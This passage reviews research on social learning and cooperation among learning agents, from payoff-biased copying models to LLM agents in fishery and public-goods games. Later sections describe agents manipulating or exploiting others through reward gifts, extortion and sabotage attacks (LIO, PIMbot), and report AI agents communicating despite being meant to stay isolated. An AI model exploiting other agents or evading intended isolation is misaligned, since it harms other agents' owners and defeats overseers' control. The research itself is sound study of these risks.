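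In the simulation, 60% of one group and 10% of the other began with the good norm. When agents never observed outsiders, the norm took over the first group and died out in the second. It also failed to spread when 1% of observations were of outsiders, but at 2% it took over both groups.

A rough calculation explains the difference. Once the first group has converted, its members earn 3 while those in the second earn about 1, so an agent in the second group that sees an outsider copies it about 88% of the time. But an early convert earns only about 0.5 among neighbours that earn 1, so it tends to switch back. This loss is greatest when about 15% of the second group has converted, at about 1.7% of the group per round. If agents observe outsiders 1% of the time, copying them converts about 0.7% of the group per round, which is too little to offset the loss. At 2%, it converts about 1.5%, which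 is close enough for a chance fluctuation to carry the group past one third converted.

Lehmann and colleagues objected in 2008 that cultural transmission can make it harder for altruism to evolve. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, reply that this objection assumes payoffs influence copying only weakly compared with the flow of norms between groups. They simulated 500 groups of 100 agents, half of which started with each norm, and let agents look outside their group 2% of the time. When payoffs had little influence on copying, the share of variation in norms that lay between groups fell to about 20%. When payoffs had a strong influence, it stayed at about 80%, so the groups remained distinct.

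But strong selection can also stop a good norm from spreading. If only one group has the norm and agents elsewhere observe outside groups at random, the few converts in each of the other groups switch back. With 500 groups and 2% of observations made outside an agent's own group, an agent sees the good group only about 0.004% of the time. If it could see just two neighbouring groups, one of them the good one, the figure would be 1%. Boyd and colleagues explain that copying only from neighbouring groups can lead one group after another to adopt the norm. The norm can also spread if groups that lack it are more likely to die out and members of a surviving group take their place.

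In *Boyd and Richerson’s group selection*, Collins asks whether this process deserves the name "group selection", since a norm seems to need an individual advantage in a new group to spread there. He is right about the advantage. Boyd and colleagues say that altruism cannot spread in the 2002 model because no group favours it. If an agent copied a cooperator from a rich group and then cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma at home, it would earn less than its neighbours, so they would not copy it.

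The behaviour must also be visible. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts radio antennas, which neighbouring crews can see and imitate, with an effective bookkeeping system, which they might never copy. Restraint in Harvest is more like the bookkeeping, because an observer can't easily tell a spared apple from one that nobody has reached.

### Conformity combined with punishment

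Punishing defectors can make cooperating more rewarding than defecting within a group, but cooperators who punish do worse than those who don't. Copying successful agents therefore spreads the habit of leaving punishment to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) argue in *Why People Punish Defectors* that a slight tendency to copy the majority is enough to prevent this.

In their model, the fraction p of cooperators changes in each round by

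p(1 − p) × [(1 − a)D + a(2p − 1)].

D is the payoff advantage of cooperators over defectors, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The parameter a, from 0 to 1, is the strength of conformity. The term a(2p − 1) is positive when cooperators are the majority and negative when they are the minority.

Without punishment, D = −1. Even if nearly everyone cooperates, conformity can keep the group cooperating only if a is greater than one half. Henrich and Boyd consider this implausible, because a population that conformed so strongly would never adopt anything new, however useful.

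A much smaller a is enough to sustain punishment. When nearly everyone cooperates, punishers have only occasional mistakes to punish, so other cooperators gain little by not punishing. If agents fail to carry out their intentions with probability e, punishing costs f, and being punished costs q, the conformity needed is

a > ef / (q(1 − e) + 2ef).

In a group of ten, if an agent loses 3 points by cooperating, 1 by punishing and 2 by being punished, and agents make mistakes 2% of the time, a must exceed only 0.01. Defectors then lose more from punishment than they would by cooperating. Agents might also punish those who fail to punish. Each stage of this kind multiplies the required a by roughly the group size times the error rate, here 0.2, so one more stage lowers it to about 0.002. In a group of 100 with the same error rate, further stages would not help, because the factor would be about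 2.

In a simulation by Gupta and colleagues, cooperation depended heavily on punishment. Ten rule-based agents harvested a shared stock. They copied higher earners' harvesting effort, readiness to monitor others and views on how much an agent should take. Cooperation faded after the researchers disabled punishment in round 15, although the agents could still copy one another.

Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that a group in which nobody cooperates or punishes is also stable. Conformity favours whatever is already common, so it protects that outcome as well as it protects cooperation. In a group of learners that have all become greedy, it would delay any recovery. Lehmann and Feldman raised a related objection in 2008, finding that conformity makes it harder for a rare altruistic behaviour to become more common. Boyd and colleagues answer that Lehmann and Feldman's model mixes all the groups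 in every generation, so no group can stay cooperative for long. With less mixing, a cooperative group can remain so and influence others. This answers the objection about how cooperation spreads, but the first group must still become cooperative by chance.

In van den Berg and colleagues' experiment, the people who looked at others' choices were not conformists in this sense. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if they saw more cooperators. Those who had just defected switched to cooperation about 35% of the time, however many cooperators they saw. True conformists would also have copied a defecting majority, so these people's cooperation does not show that conformity alone would help.

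### The period over which payoffs are compared

Overharvesting brings larger catches than restraint at first and smaller ones later, so the result of a comparison depends on when agents make it. In a hypothetical example, two groups of ten agents each have their own stock of 100 fish. After each harvest, a remaining stock of S fish grows by S(1 − S/100), which is Gupta and colleagues' growth equation with a growth rate of 1. One group takes a third of its stock each round and the other takes 60%. The table shows the average catch per agent per round since the start, and the chance that a restrained agent copies a greedy one it meets, with δ = 1.

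| Rounds averaged | Restrained | Greedy | Chance of copying greed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 94% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 76% |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 32% |

Restraint spreads if the agents wait ten rounds before copying. If they copy after every round, most restrained agents that meet a greedy one will switch before the harm from greed appears, and there may soon be no restrained group left to copy.

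A longer record is not always better, though. The greedy group's catch per round falls below the other group's in round 3, but its large early catches keep its average ahead through round 6. Agents that judged each other only by the latest round would notice the decline sooner, unless they had already copied the greedy group in the first two rounds. The comparison has to include the period when overuse reduces the catch, without giving too much weight to the large catches before it.

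Comparing agents over a longer period also fails to favor restraint when greedy and restrained agents share one fish stock. If a greedy agent takes 6% of the stock each round and a restrained one takes 3%, the greedy agent earns twice as much in every round until the fish are gone. Depletion reduces both agents' catches in the same proportion, so the greedy agent stays ahead however long the comparison lasts. A longer period helps only if more of the later losses fall on the agents who caused them, as when each group has its own stock.

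In repeated games, a selfish learner can end up with a lower payoff because of how its partner responds. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, found that when selection acts on the learning rules themselves, based on long-run payoffs, rules that maximise only the learner's own payoff are unstable in most classical two-player repeated games. The long run includes the other player's learning, so these payoffs reflect what happens after a selfish learner has taught its partner to be selfish too.

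Ren and Zeng also found that agents with longer memories cooperated more. Their agents were deep Q-networks playing the prisoner's dilemma on a grid. Each agent's payoff was a weighted average over past rounds, in which a round m steps back had weight α^m. The average left out rounds with a weight below 1%, so it covered 7 rounds for α = 0.5 and 44 for α = 0.9. The agents' reward also depended on how their payoff compared with the population's average payoff from the other action. The result is weak evidence about the comparison period, because a longer memory also gave agents more information about their neighbours' past behaviour, which they could use to choose whom to play with, and because the game has no stock that overuse could run down.

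### When the copied agent's success helps the group

Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger client fish but prefer the clients' mucus, and a client that loses mucus may swim away. *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating* reports that, after watching adults, young cleaners learned to eat against their preference, which prolonged their interactions with model clients. The young fish learned by observing consequences, not simply by copying the adults. But copying the best-fed cleaner would also favour cooperation here, because a cleaner that cheats loses its meal.

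Payoff-biased copying spreads cooperation when two conditions hold. First, the agents that appear richest over the period of comparison must owe their lead to behaviour that maintains the shared resource. Second, that behaviour must benefit the copier among its own neighbours, at least once enough of them have adopted it. Experimenters can check the first condition before they allow copying by recording whether the highest earners leave the resource better or worse off. They can check the second by moving a few restrained agents into a greedy group and seeing whether those agents still earn more than their neighbours.

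## Does social learning help language-model agents cooperate?

The agents described so far learn by adjusting numbers or following a copying formula. A language-model agent's network usually stays fixed while it plays, and the agent learns about its neighbours from text in its prompt. If the text shows that villager 4 caught the most fish yesterday, the agent can fish as hard as villager 4. But it can also work out that the lake will soon be empty if everyone does, and could then avoid copying a neighbour whose lead comes from overfishing.

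In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had groups of five language-model agents fish a lake that could hold 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches in private, saw what everyone had taken, and talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the 100-ton limit, so a group could take 50 tons a month indefinitely. Two other scenarios, about sheep and river pollution, used the same arithmetic. The best of 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, and most models never did. Conversation, most of it negotiation, reduced overuse by 21%. Those models are long out of date, but later experiments took up a question this one left open, which is whether agents benefit more from learning from their neighbours or from agreeing on a rule with them.

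### A fishery with a vote

Gupta and colleagues tested the two separately. In their fishery, ten agents share a lake with room for 300 fish. In each round an agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is

α × effort × number of fish in the lake,

where α is a constant. The prompt leaves out this formula and the growth rate of the fish, so the agents have to infer both from what happens. Each agent also has to eat a fixed number of fish per round, and it starves if its savings fall below zero. The growth rate is 0.2 in a harsh version of the lake and 0.6 in a rich one. By the growth equation, the group can take at most 15 fish per round from the harsh lake without running it down, and 45 from the rich one.

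Every agent starts with a personal norm, a sentence that is either altruistic ("Preserve the lake for future generations") or selfish ("Take as much as you can before others do"). After fishing, it can fine another agent. The prompt includes a cost to the punisher, although the paper's list of parameters sets that cost at zero. The agent also reads how hard the others fished and how much they have earned, and may revise its norm. Finally, each agent proposes a policy for the village, and they all vote. The winning policy appears word for word in every agent's prompt in the next round, but fines are the only way to enforce it.

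The rule-based agents in the same paper copied richer agents by formula, whereas the language models only read about richer agents and did not have to copy them. This is observational learning, which becomes payoff-biased copying only if the model imitates the top earner.

Gupta and colleagues tested what kept the fishery going by removing social learning, voting or both from groups of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B agents. They ran 10 trials of up to 50 rounds for each combination of model, lake and starting norms. A trial ended early if the fish stock collapsed or any agent starved.

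| Social learning | Voting | Mean rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 16.2 |
| Yes | No | 17.6 |
| No | Yes | 27.1 |
| Yes | Yes | about 23.0 |

The last figure follows from the other three and the overall mean of 21.0, if all four conditions had the same number of trials.

The paper compares the conditions with overall means, not with each other. For instance, groups with neither mechanism lasted significantly less long than the overall mean, which includes those same groups. That doesn't show whether social learning was better than having neither mechanism. A rough calculation from the published test statistics gives survival times a standard deviation of about 20 rounds, so the difference between two conditions with 180 trials each has a standard error of about 2 rounds. The gain of 1.3 rounds from social learning alone could therefore easily be chance. Groups with voting alone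 lasted 9.5 rounds longer than groups with social learning alone, which is unlikely to be chance. Adding social learning to voting seems to have shortened survival by about 4 rounds, which is close to the usual threshold for significance.

Selfish groups that could vote but not see how their peers fared did best, averaging 38.2 rounds, compared with 27.1 for all groups with voting alone. Gupta and colleagues suggest that social learning can make selfish groups unstable because agents imitate short-term winners.

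The catch formula shows how this could happen. Fines aside, the agents that fish hardest stay ahead in every round until the fish are gone, because all the agents share one stock. The same was true of the greedy agents in the previous section. In a group that starts out selfish, the payoffs therefore seem to support the starting norm. If one agent raises its effort, it moves ahead, and others that copy it speed up the collapse. Voting can change this because a limit on effort applies to everyone, so an agent that supports the limit doesn't fall behind its neighbours as long as they comply.

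The agents' proposals show some of this learning. In the rich lake, with both mechanisms in place, DeepSeek-R1 agents began by proposing full effort. By round 10 they proposed an effort of 0.6, and by round 50 they proposed a strict range of 0.6 to 0.65 with penalties. GPT-4o agents also started at full effort but took until round 30 to propose 0.6.

The 38.2 rounds may not reflect restraint alone, because a trial also ends when an agent fishes too little and starves. In the main experiment, some altruistic groups of smaller models starved in the rich lake. A selfish starting norm may therefore have helped partly by keeping everyone fed. That could explain the lower average for mixed and altruistic groups with voting alone, which must have been only about 21.5 rounds.

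The benefit also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3. Across the seven models in the main experiment, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival in the rich lake, and the mix of starting norms accounted for 2%.

### Copying in groups of 4 and 64

Agents need to be able to communicate as a group to hold a vote, but assistants working for thousands of separate users may share a resource without being able to do so. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied what happens when the users copy each other's choice of assistant.

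Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies in plain English and then turned them into short programs. Each prompt specified either a collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic", or a selfish one. Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games. Large groups were affordable because the programs could play without further calls to the model.

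All three games last 20 rounds, and agents see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, an agent keeps 1 point or puts it into a pot that is doubled and split equally among everyone. In the collective-risk game, everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group gives up 1 point each. In the common-pool game, an agent harvests with restraint or takes twice as much, and the resource is permanently depleted if everyone takes the larger amount in the first round.

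The simulation had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, either collective or selfish. In every generation, each user's assistant played about four games in randomly formed groups. The user then met another user at random and might copy that user's model and attitude, under the copying formula from the previous section with δ = 1. A user who did so drew a new program of the same type instead of copying the other user's program. Because payoffs ran from 0 to 1, a user with the lowest possible payoff copied one with the highest with a probability of only 73%. Occasionally a user changed model or attitude at random. The table shows averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total reward the game allows and 100% at the highest.

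| Game | Group size | Users with collective attitude | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. The collective-risk game's score of 23% is close to the 24% that a group of 64 gets when nobody ever contributes. The lowest possible total in that game occurs when the group falls one contributor short and the contributions are wasted.

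This happened partly because copying removed strategies that would have worked if everyone had used them. In the common-pool game, groups made up entirely of Claude's or GPT's collective strategies achieved high welfare at every size tested, up to 256 agents. In the other two games, with groups of 64, GPT's selfish type had the most users, with 65% in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. Yet in the public goods game, GPT earned close to the minimum possible when groups were made up mostly of its selfish strategies.

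Willis and colleagues think selection between groups probably explains why cooperation survived better in groups of four. If half the users are collective, about one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of collective users, while a random group of 64 almost never will. Such groups can earn enough that others copy their members, even if collective users do worse than selfish ones in mixed groups.

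However, one of their checks raises a doubt about this explanation. They note that selection between groups depends on the luck of being in a good group, which averages out over more games per generation. Yet when they went from 4 games per generation to 16, the share of collective users stayed within two percentage points of the original in every game.

Another possibility is that cooperating sometimes benefits the cooperator in a small group because many of the strategies respond to it. In a public goods group of four, a contributor gives up 1 point and gets half a point back, and it recovers the rest if it leads one other agent to contribute. In a group of 64, it gets back only 0.03 points and would need to lead 31 others to contribute to break even. Claude's and GPT's typical collective strategies resembled a rule of cooperating if at least one of three opponents did so in the last round,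 so a single contributor could plausibly sustain cooperation in a group of four.

A label such as "selfish" can also be misleading. When Willis and colleagues quadrupled the weight of payoffs in copying, the share of collective users in common-pool groups of four fell from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose slightly, to 94%. Gemini's selfish type accounted for 87% of users, and its strategies harvest carefully enough in small groups to keep welfare high. In groups of 64, the same increase left welfare at 8% in the common-pool game and 1% in the public goods game.

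The simulation shows which assistants payoff-biased copying favours. It has no comparison group of users who improve their assistants without looking at others, so it cannot show whether users would have reached a better outcome by learning alone.

### Comparing payoffs beyond one's own group

Cooperation is harder in a larger group, but a larger population can make it easier if the groups stay small. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in another collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If total contributions fall short of 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. Each player's fair share is 20 units, or 2 per round.

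Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed exactly that. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. The table shows how much each player would end up with, on average, if both models behaved this way and p = 0.9.

| Group | Total contributed | Each Gemini player | Each Qwen player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Gemini | 120 | 20 | – |
| Five Gemini, one Qwen | 118 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
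| Six Qwen | 108 | – | 2.2 |

The Qwen player in the mixed group causes the failure and still finishes ahead of its partners. An agent that compares itself only with the others in its group would copy the Qwen player. Huynh and colleagues prove that within any one game, whoever contributes less can expect to earn more, unless the group fails and is certain to lose everything.

They then used the payoffs from real games between the models to simulate copying. When the population consisted of a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen. At p = 0.9, groups reached the target 47% of the time under this selection, compared with 76% when the model was picked at random. When the population had 30 agents that met in random groups of six, copying favoured Gemini at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, because agents could compare themselves with members of successful groups. The switch to Gemini occurred in populations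 as small as seven or eight agents. At p = 0.1, where reaching the target costs more than it is worth, copying favoured Qwen in both populations.

This result agrees with the finding for rule-based agents that cooperation can spread when agents see the members of more successful groups. But it is fragile, because Gemini's advantage did not persist under weak selection, and the winner could change when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the other models from the competition.

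### Sharing observations

Information is easier to share than fish, because the agent that gives it away still has it. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would share information without being told to. The study followed a July 2026 incident in which AI agents began communicating with one another during tests, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

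Five copies of a model each had to work out eight hidden mathematical functions. An agent could test 8 inputs per function, then had to write code to predict the outputs for new inputs. A perfect prediction scored 1, and always predicting zero scored about 0.5. In the main comparison, all five agents had the same functions, but nobody told them so. In one condition, the prompt also included one sentence about a shared message board, with no mention of other agents and no request to cooperate.

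Eichhorn and colleagues ran each of 13 models ten times with the board and ten times without it. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Score without board | Messages per run | Change with board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.315 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.104 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.012 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0 | +0.001 |
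| GPT-6 Luna | 0.504 | 0 | +0.010 |

Google's Argon scored below Sol and Astra without the board but reached 0.943 with it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 posted no messages, like Opus and Luna. DeepSeek V4 Pro posted about eight messages per run, but its score did not improve.

Argon's lead seems to come from how early its agents talked. Five agents with eight trials each have 40 trials between them for every function, but they get the full benefit only if they avoid trying similar inputs. In one run that Eichhorn and colleagues describe, an Argon agent asked the others to hold their trials until the first results were in, and the agents then divided up the remaining inputs. In an Astra run on the same functions, the agents first shared results after using seven of their eight trials. Fable's agents mostly solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end, usually too late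 to help the others.

Agents had less need to talk when each had more data. With 32 trials per function, Sol and Astra posted much less and their gains largely disappeared. They also posted less with 4 trials, when they needed help most, than with 8 or 16. Agents kept talking mainly when the conversation proved relevant. In runs with 16 trials, after first reading a peer's message, Sol agents posted about 8 messages per run if they had no functions in common and about 32 if they had all eight in common.

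In a further test, Eichhorn and colleagues removed the board and its tools and left a note in a shared folder that the prompt did not mention. The note, from a fictitious "Agent 006", asked for data. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in the folder in every run with 4 or 8 trials per function. Some Fable agents ignored the note, describing it in their reasoning as irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate.

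These are large gains from social learning, but the task had no conflict of interest. Each agent's score depended only on its own predictions, so agents had no reason to mislead each other. In Harvest, by contrast, an agent that told the others where the apples were would have fewer left to eat. Every model ran at low reasoning effort and worked only with copies of itself, so the silent models might have behaved differently under other settings.

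### Copying skills at equal cost

Agents with no conflict over the result can still have a conflict over who does the searching. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) studied agents that each pursue their own reward but can copy what their peers have found. Trying new options uses tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, so each agent, like the novices in Goal Cycle, would prefer to leave the search to others.

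The first test used 25 options with different average payoffs. Ten agents chose an option in each of 100 rounds, and could first look at a peer's last choice and its payoff. A simple algorithm earned about 0.26 points more per round when it could observe peers than when it worked alone. Three small language models earned between 30% and 52% less reward per token when they could observe peers, although the drop was statistically significant only for GPT-OSS-20B.

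The problem arose because the GPT-OSS groups settled on a few good options and stopped looking for better ones, not because agents chose poorly whom to copy. When an agent used a copied option, that option was better than anything the agent had found itself 93% of the time. Another model, Qwen3-14B, used so many tokens deciding whether and whom to observe that it often ran out before choosing an option. It completed 81% of its rounds, compared with 98% when it worked alone. Jha and colleagues fixed the first problem by forcing some independent search and the second by reserving tokens for the choice itself. Neither change gave the social groups a reliable advantage over solo agents treated the same way.

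The second test is closer to how developers use agents. Five agents each kept a library of skill files, which are instructions that a model reads before a task. The task was to write answers that met several constraints at once. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise a skill, test a skill more thoroughly, copy a peer's skill, or leave its library unchanged. Jha and colleagues ran six groups of each kind with GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, and measured how many new tasks the agents got completely right.

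When social groups and independent learners used the same total number of tokens for learning, summed over all agents, the social groups did not clearly do better with either model. They were ahead by 0.14 percentage points with GPT-OSS (standard error 0.35) and by 0.98 points with GLM (standard error 0.85).

Copying did help agents reach that result sooner or with fewer tokens, depending on the model. GLM groups improved sooner, averaging 1.3 points higher than solo agents over the course of learning, but the solo agents had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS groups improved no faster but used a third fewer learning tokens. Part of that reduction came from the design, which required each new revision, but not a copied skill, to go through 100 test examples.

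The agents also ended up depending on fewer discoveries. At the end of a GPT-OSS run, the five skills in use traced back to a single first revision on average, compared with almost five when the agents worked alone. In GLM groups, the skills traced back to about two.

Jha and colleagues gave each GLM agent four chances to copy, either all in the first ten rounds or spread over the whole run. Agents with the spread-out chances finished 2.4 points higher. In the early rounds, about a fifth of the copied skills were still the unimproved file that every agent had started with, while later copies nearly always contained something new.

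The models might do better if they did not decide when to copy. In another version, a random rule chose between revising a skill and copying a peer, and a standard search program picked which skill to use. These groups used about a quarter as many learning tokens as the same program working alone and ended within about one point of its accuracy. With equal resources, the GLM groups under the random rule were 1.6 points ahead, with a standard error of 0.4. A rule that learned which peers to copy had no clear advantage over choosing at random, perhaps because copying had already made the peers' skills nearly identical.

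## How can an agent misuse its power to reward others?

An agent can reward others for behaviour that the group needs, such as cleaning the river in Cleanup, but also for behaviour that only it wants. In Chelărescu's Harvest example, an agent that can give unlimited rewards uses them to get the others to explore less, and keeps nearly all the apples. The example is hypothetical and would work only under several conditions.

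### The price of keeping others away

The gifts have to outweigh what the recipients expect to lose. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) works out the price in a simpler setting, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and a principal can attach a payment to any of them. If the learner always picks the option that looks best, the payment for option a must exceed

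max_b μ̂_b − μ̂_a,

where μ̂_a is the learner's current estimate of the average reward from a, and the maximum is over all the options b. Suppose that an agent in Harvest expects 0.2 apples per step from roaming the field and 0.05 from staying in a corner. A gift of just over 0.15 points per step will keep it in the corner.

The reward needed to keep the recipient in the corner depends on how much it expects to gain by roaming, and that estimate may be wrong. An agent that has not yet found the rich patches expects little from roaming, so a small reward is enough early in training. While it stays in the corner, it learns nothing that would raise its estimate. Random exploration works against the giver, because the recipient will sometimes find a full patch and revise its estimate, but most learners explore less as training goes on.

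The gifts must also depend on what the recipient does. An agent that gets the same gift in the corner and in the field has no reason to prefer the corner. The giver therefore has to see where the others are, which is difficult in Harvest because each agent sees only a limited area.

Finally, the giver needs a very large budget. Giving nine agents 0.15 points each per step takes 1,350 points over a 1,000-step episode. The fixed budget of 40 points in Lupu and Precup's experiment would last about 30 steps. Under their zero-sum rule, the giver would need to gain more than 1,350 apples from the others' absence. This might work if the group were about to strip the field, because the others would then expect to find few apples and accept much smaller rewards. Such a deal could leave everyone better off, as can happen when a government buys back fishing licences.

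LIO's design does not rule out Chelărescu's scenario. A LIO agent learns to give whatever gifts increase its own environment reward. A rival that stays away in Harvest can increase that reward, just as an agent that cleans the river does in Cleanup. The collective return might not reveal the problem, because an agent that harvests alone has a reason to conserve the resource, as Perolat and colleagues' solitary agent learned to do. The equality score, however, would be close to 0.1.

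The same kind of reward can also encourage exploration. In *PIMAEX* (2025), agents reward their peers for influencing them to discover new states.

### A partner rewarded for losing

As evidence of the danger, Chelărescu cited Yang and colleagues' warning that an agent might misuse its incentive function to exploit others. This happened in one of the Yang team's own experiments, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a LIO agent defected while rewarding an ordinary learner for cooperating. The table shows the environment reward per round for this outcome and two others.

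| Outcome | LIO agent | Ordinary learner | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Only the ordinary learner cooperates | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Both cooperate | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Two ordinary learners in this game usually end up defecting. Replacing one of them with a LIO agent raises the collective return from −4 to −3. The LIO agent's return rises from −2 to 0, but the return of its partner, which cooperates, falls from −2 to −3. Someone who saw only the collective return would conclude that the pair had got halfway to full cooperation.

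The equality score does not work with negative returns, but adding 3 points to every payoff fixes this without changing the players' choices. The score is then 1 when both defect and 0.5 when only one cooperates.

The exploitation comes from the difference between the two agents, since two LIO agents in the same game cooperate. Zhou and colleagues warn that agents able to shape others' learning easily exploit those with simpler learning rules or less computing power. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports the same pattern without gifts. A new agent learned to extort a partner that adapted to its opponent during each episode but was otherwise fixed. When two such extorters were then trained against each other, they became more cooperative.

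### Is the partner cheated or paid?

Whether the LIO agent's partner gets a bad deal depends on what the gifts are worth to the partner. If the LIO agent gives 1.5 points for cooperating and nothing for defecting, the partner's learning algorithm records −1.5 for cooperating with a defector and −2 for defecting against one, so the partner learns to cooperate.

If the points are real money that the giver has to pay, both agents end up with −1.5, which is better for each than mutual defection. The partner is fairly paid for cooperating. If the points exist only in the training process, the partner's owner is left with −3. For instance, the owner of a warehouse robot gains nothing when a competitor's robot adds 1.5 to the reward stored in the owner's robot.

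Yang and colleagues also tested a version of Escape Room in which only one agent could use the door. When that agent used LIO, the pair's combined return came close to the maximum of 9. But the average reward of its partner, agent 2, stayed below zero even when the gifts it received counted in full, so agent 2 would have done better by never moving.

Yang and colleagues explain that the gifts did not have to stay above 1 point throughout training. Once agent 2 had learned to pull the lever, it explored less and less, and might not go back to standing still even when the gifts no longer made up for what it lost by pulling. Chelărescu's agent could give away less in the same way, by making large gifts until the others had settled in their corners and then cutting them.

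An owner who gets no benefit from the gifts has a reason to make its agent ignore them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses a similar choice, in which people decide what to tell the learning agents that act for them. In one example, two firms with the same production costs each use an agent to decide how much to produce. If one firm understates its costs to its agent, the agent produces more, the rival's agent responds by producing less, and the first firm's profit rises by an eighth. But both firms have this incentive, and when both misreport their costs, each earns 28% less than if both had told the truth.

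Owners of agents that exchange gifts could face a similar problem. An agent that ignores gifts cannot be bribed into a bad role, but if every agent in Escape Room ignored gifts, none would have a reason to pull the lever.

### An agent that gives but does not listen

In *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) used simulated robots to test what happens when one agent in a LIO group ignores the rewards other agents give it but keeps rewarding them. They ran each setting ten times.

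The manipulator consistently earned more from the environment than the others did. The group also learned faster. In two-player Escape Room, the time to reach the best total fell 37.5%, from 20,000 episodes to 12,500. With four players, where two were needed at the lever, it fell 25%, from 14,000 to 10,500.

The speed-up probably comes from deciding early which agent pulls the lever. In an ordinary LIO pair, each agent can reward the other for pulling it. An agent that ignores rewards from its partner has no incentive to pull, so only the partner can learn to. If so, assigning the roles at random before training might save as much time without favouring the manipulator.

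The group with the manipulator is more successful by the usual measure of speed, and its collective return in Escape Room is no lower, because someone has to pull the lever in any case. But the manipulator gets 10 points from the environment and its partner gets −1. If two ordinary LIO agents are equally likely to end up at the door, each can expect (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 points.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the manipulation also harms the group. Nikkhoo and colleagues report that the manipulator reached its maximum reward of 0, which requires the partner to cooperate and receive −3. The collective return is then −3 instead of the −2 that two LIO agents can reach.

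### Does a constant reward stop learning?

Nikkhoo and colleagues also had the manipulator send each of the other agents 50 points per step, whatever they did. LIO limits each gift to 2 points, but this limit is part of the sender's own network, so a manipulator can remove it. The group sometimes escaped during the first 1,800 episodes, while the agents were exploring, but its success rate then dropped sharply.

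*PIMbot*'s explanation is that 50 points is so much larger than every other reward that an agent's total is about the same whatever it does. The gradient is then zero, so the agent's policy stops changing.

This can't be the full explanation. New policies are close to random, and two agents choosing at random between the lever, the door and the starting place would escape in roughly 70% of five-step episodes. The group would have kept escaping often if it had learned nothing, so the agents must have learned something that made them worse at escaping.

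A constant reward doesn't remove the gradient, either. Take an agent that pulls the lever half the time, in a game that lasts one step. Pulling costs 1 point, standing still costs nothing, and β is the learning rate. By LIO's update rule, the agent's tendency to pull changes as follows:

| | After pulling | After standing still | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | −0.5β | 0 | −0.25β |
| Gift of 50 either way | +24.5β | −25β | −0.25β |

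The gift, a large constant reward, leaves the average update exactly the same but adds noise. Each single update is now about 100 times as large as the average, so the agent would need roughly 10,000 updates for the average to stand out. This noise can hide the useful signal, but it pushes the agent in no particular direction. With noise alone, one would expect some groups to end up escaping more often and others less.

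The rules of Escape Room may explain the collapse better. If Nikkhoo and colleagues kept the rule that an escape ends the episode, a recipient collects 50 points in gifts when someone escapes in the first step and about 245, after discounting, when nobody escapes in five steps. With an early escape, it misses out on about 195 points in gifts, far more than the 10 points it gets for using the door. Because the gifts are the same at every step, the total grows with the length of the episode, which gives every recipient a strong reason to keep the door shut.

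In the example above, suppose that pulling the lever in the first step ends the episode. Pulling then earns 49 points, while standing still earns about 245. The average push away from the lever is nearly 200 times as strong as without the gifts. This would explain why the success rate fell instead of drifting up in some runs and down in others. Researchers could test this explanation by making every episode last five steps and giving the gifts even after an escape. If the groups recovered, the incentive to prolong the episode caused the failures, but if they still failed, noise alone was enough to cause them.

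### Saboteurs and spare agents

*PIMbot* also describes one attack in which the manipulator stays where it is and does nothing, and another in which it learns to minimise its own reward. Neither attack uses gifts to mislead anyone.

Both attacks reduced the success rate to zero when the group needed every member, as in two-player Escape Room or the four-player version that requires three agents at the lever. When the four-player version required only two agents at the lever, the other three players still reached the best total without the manipulator's help.

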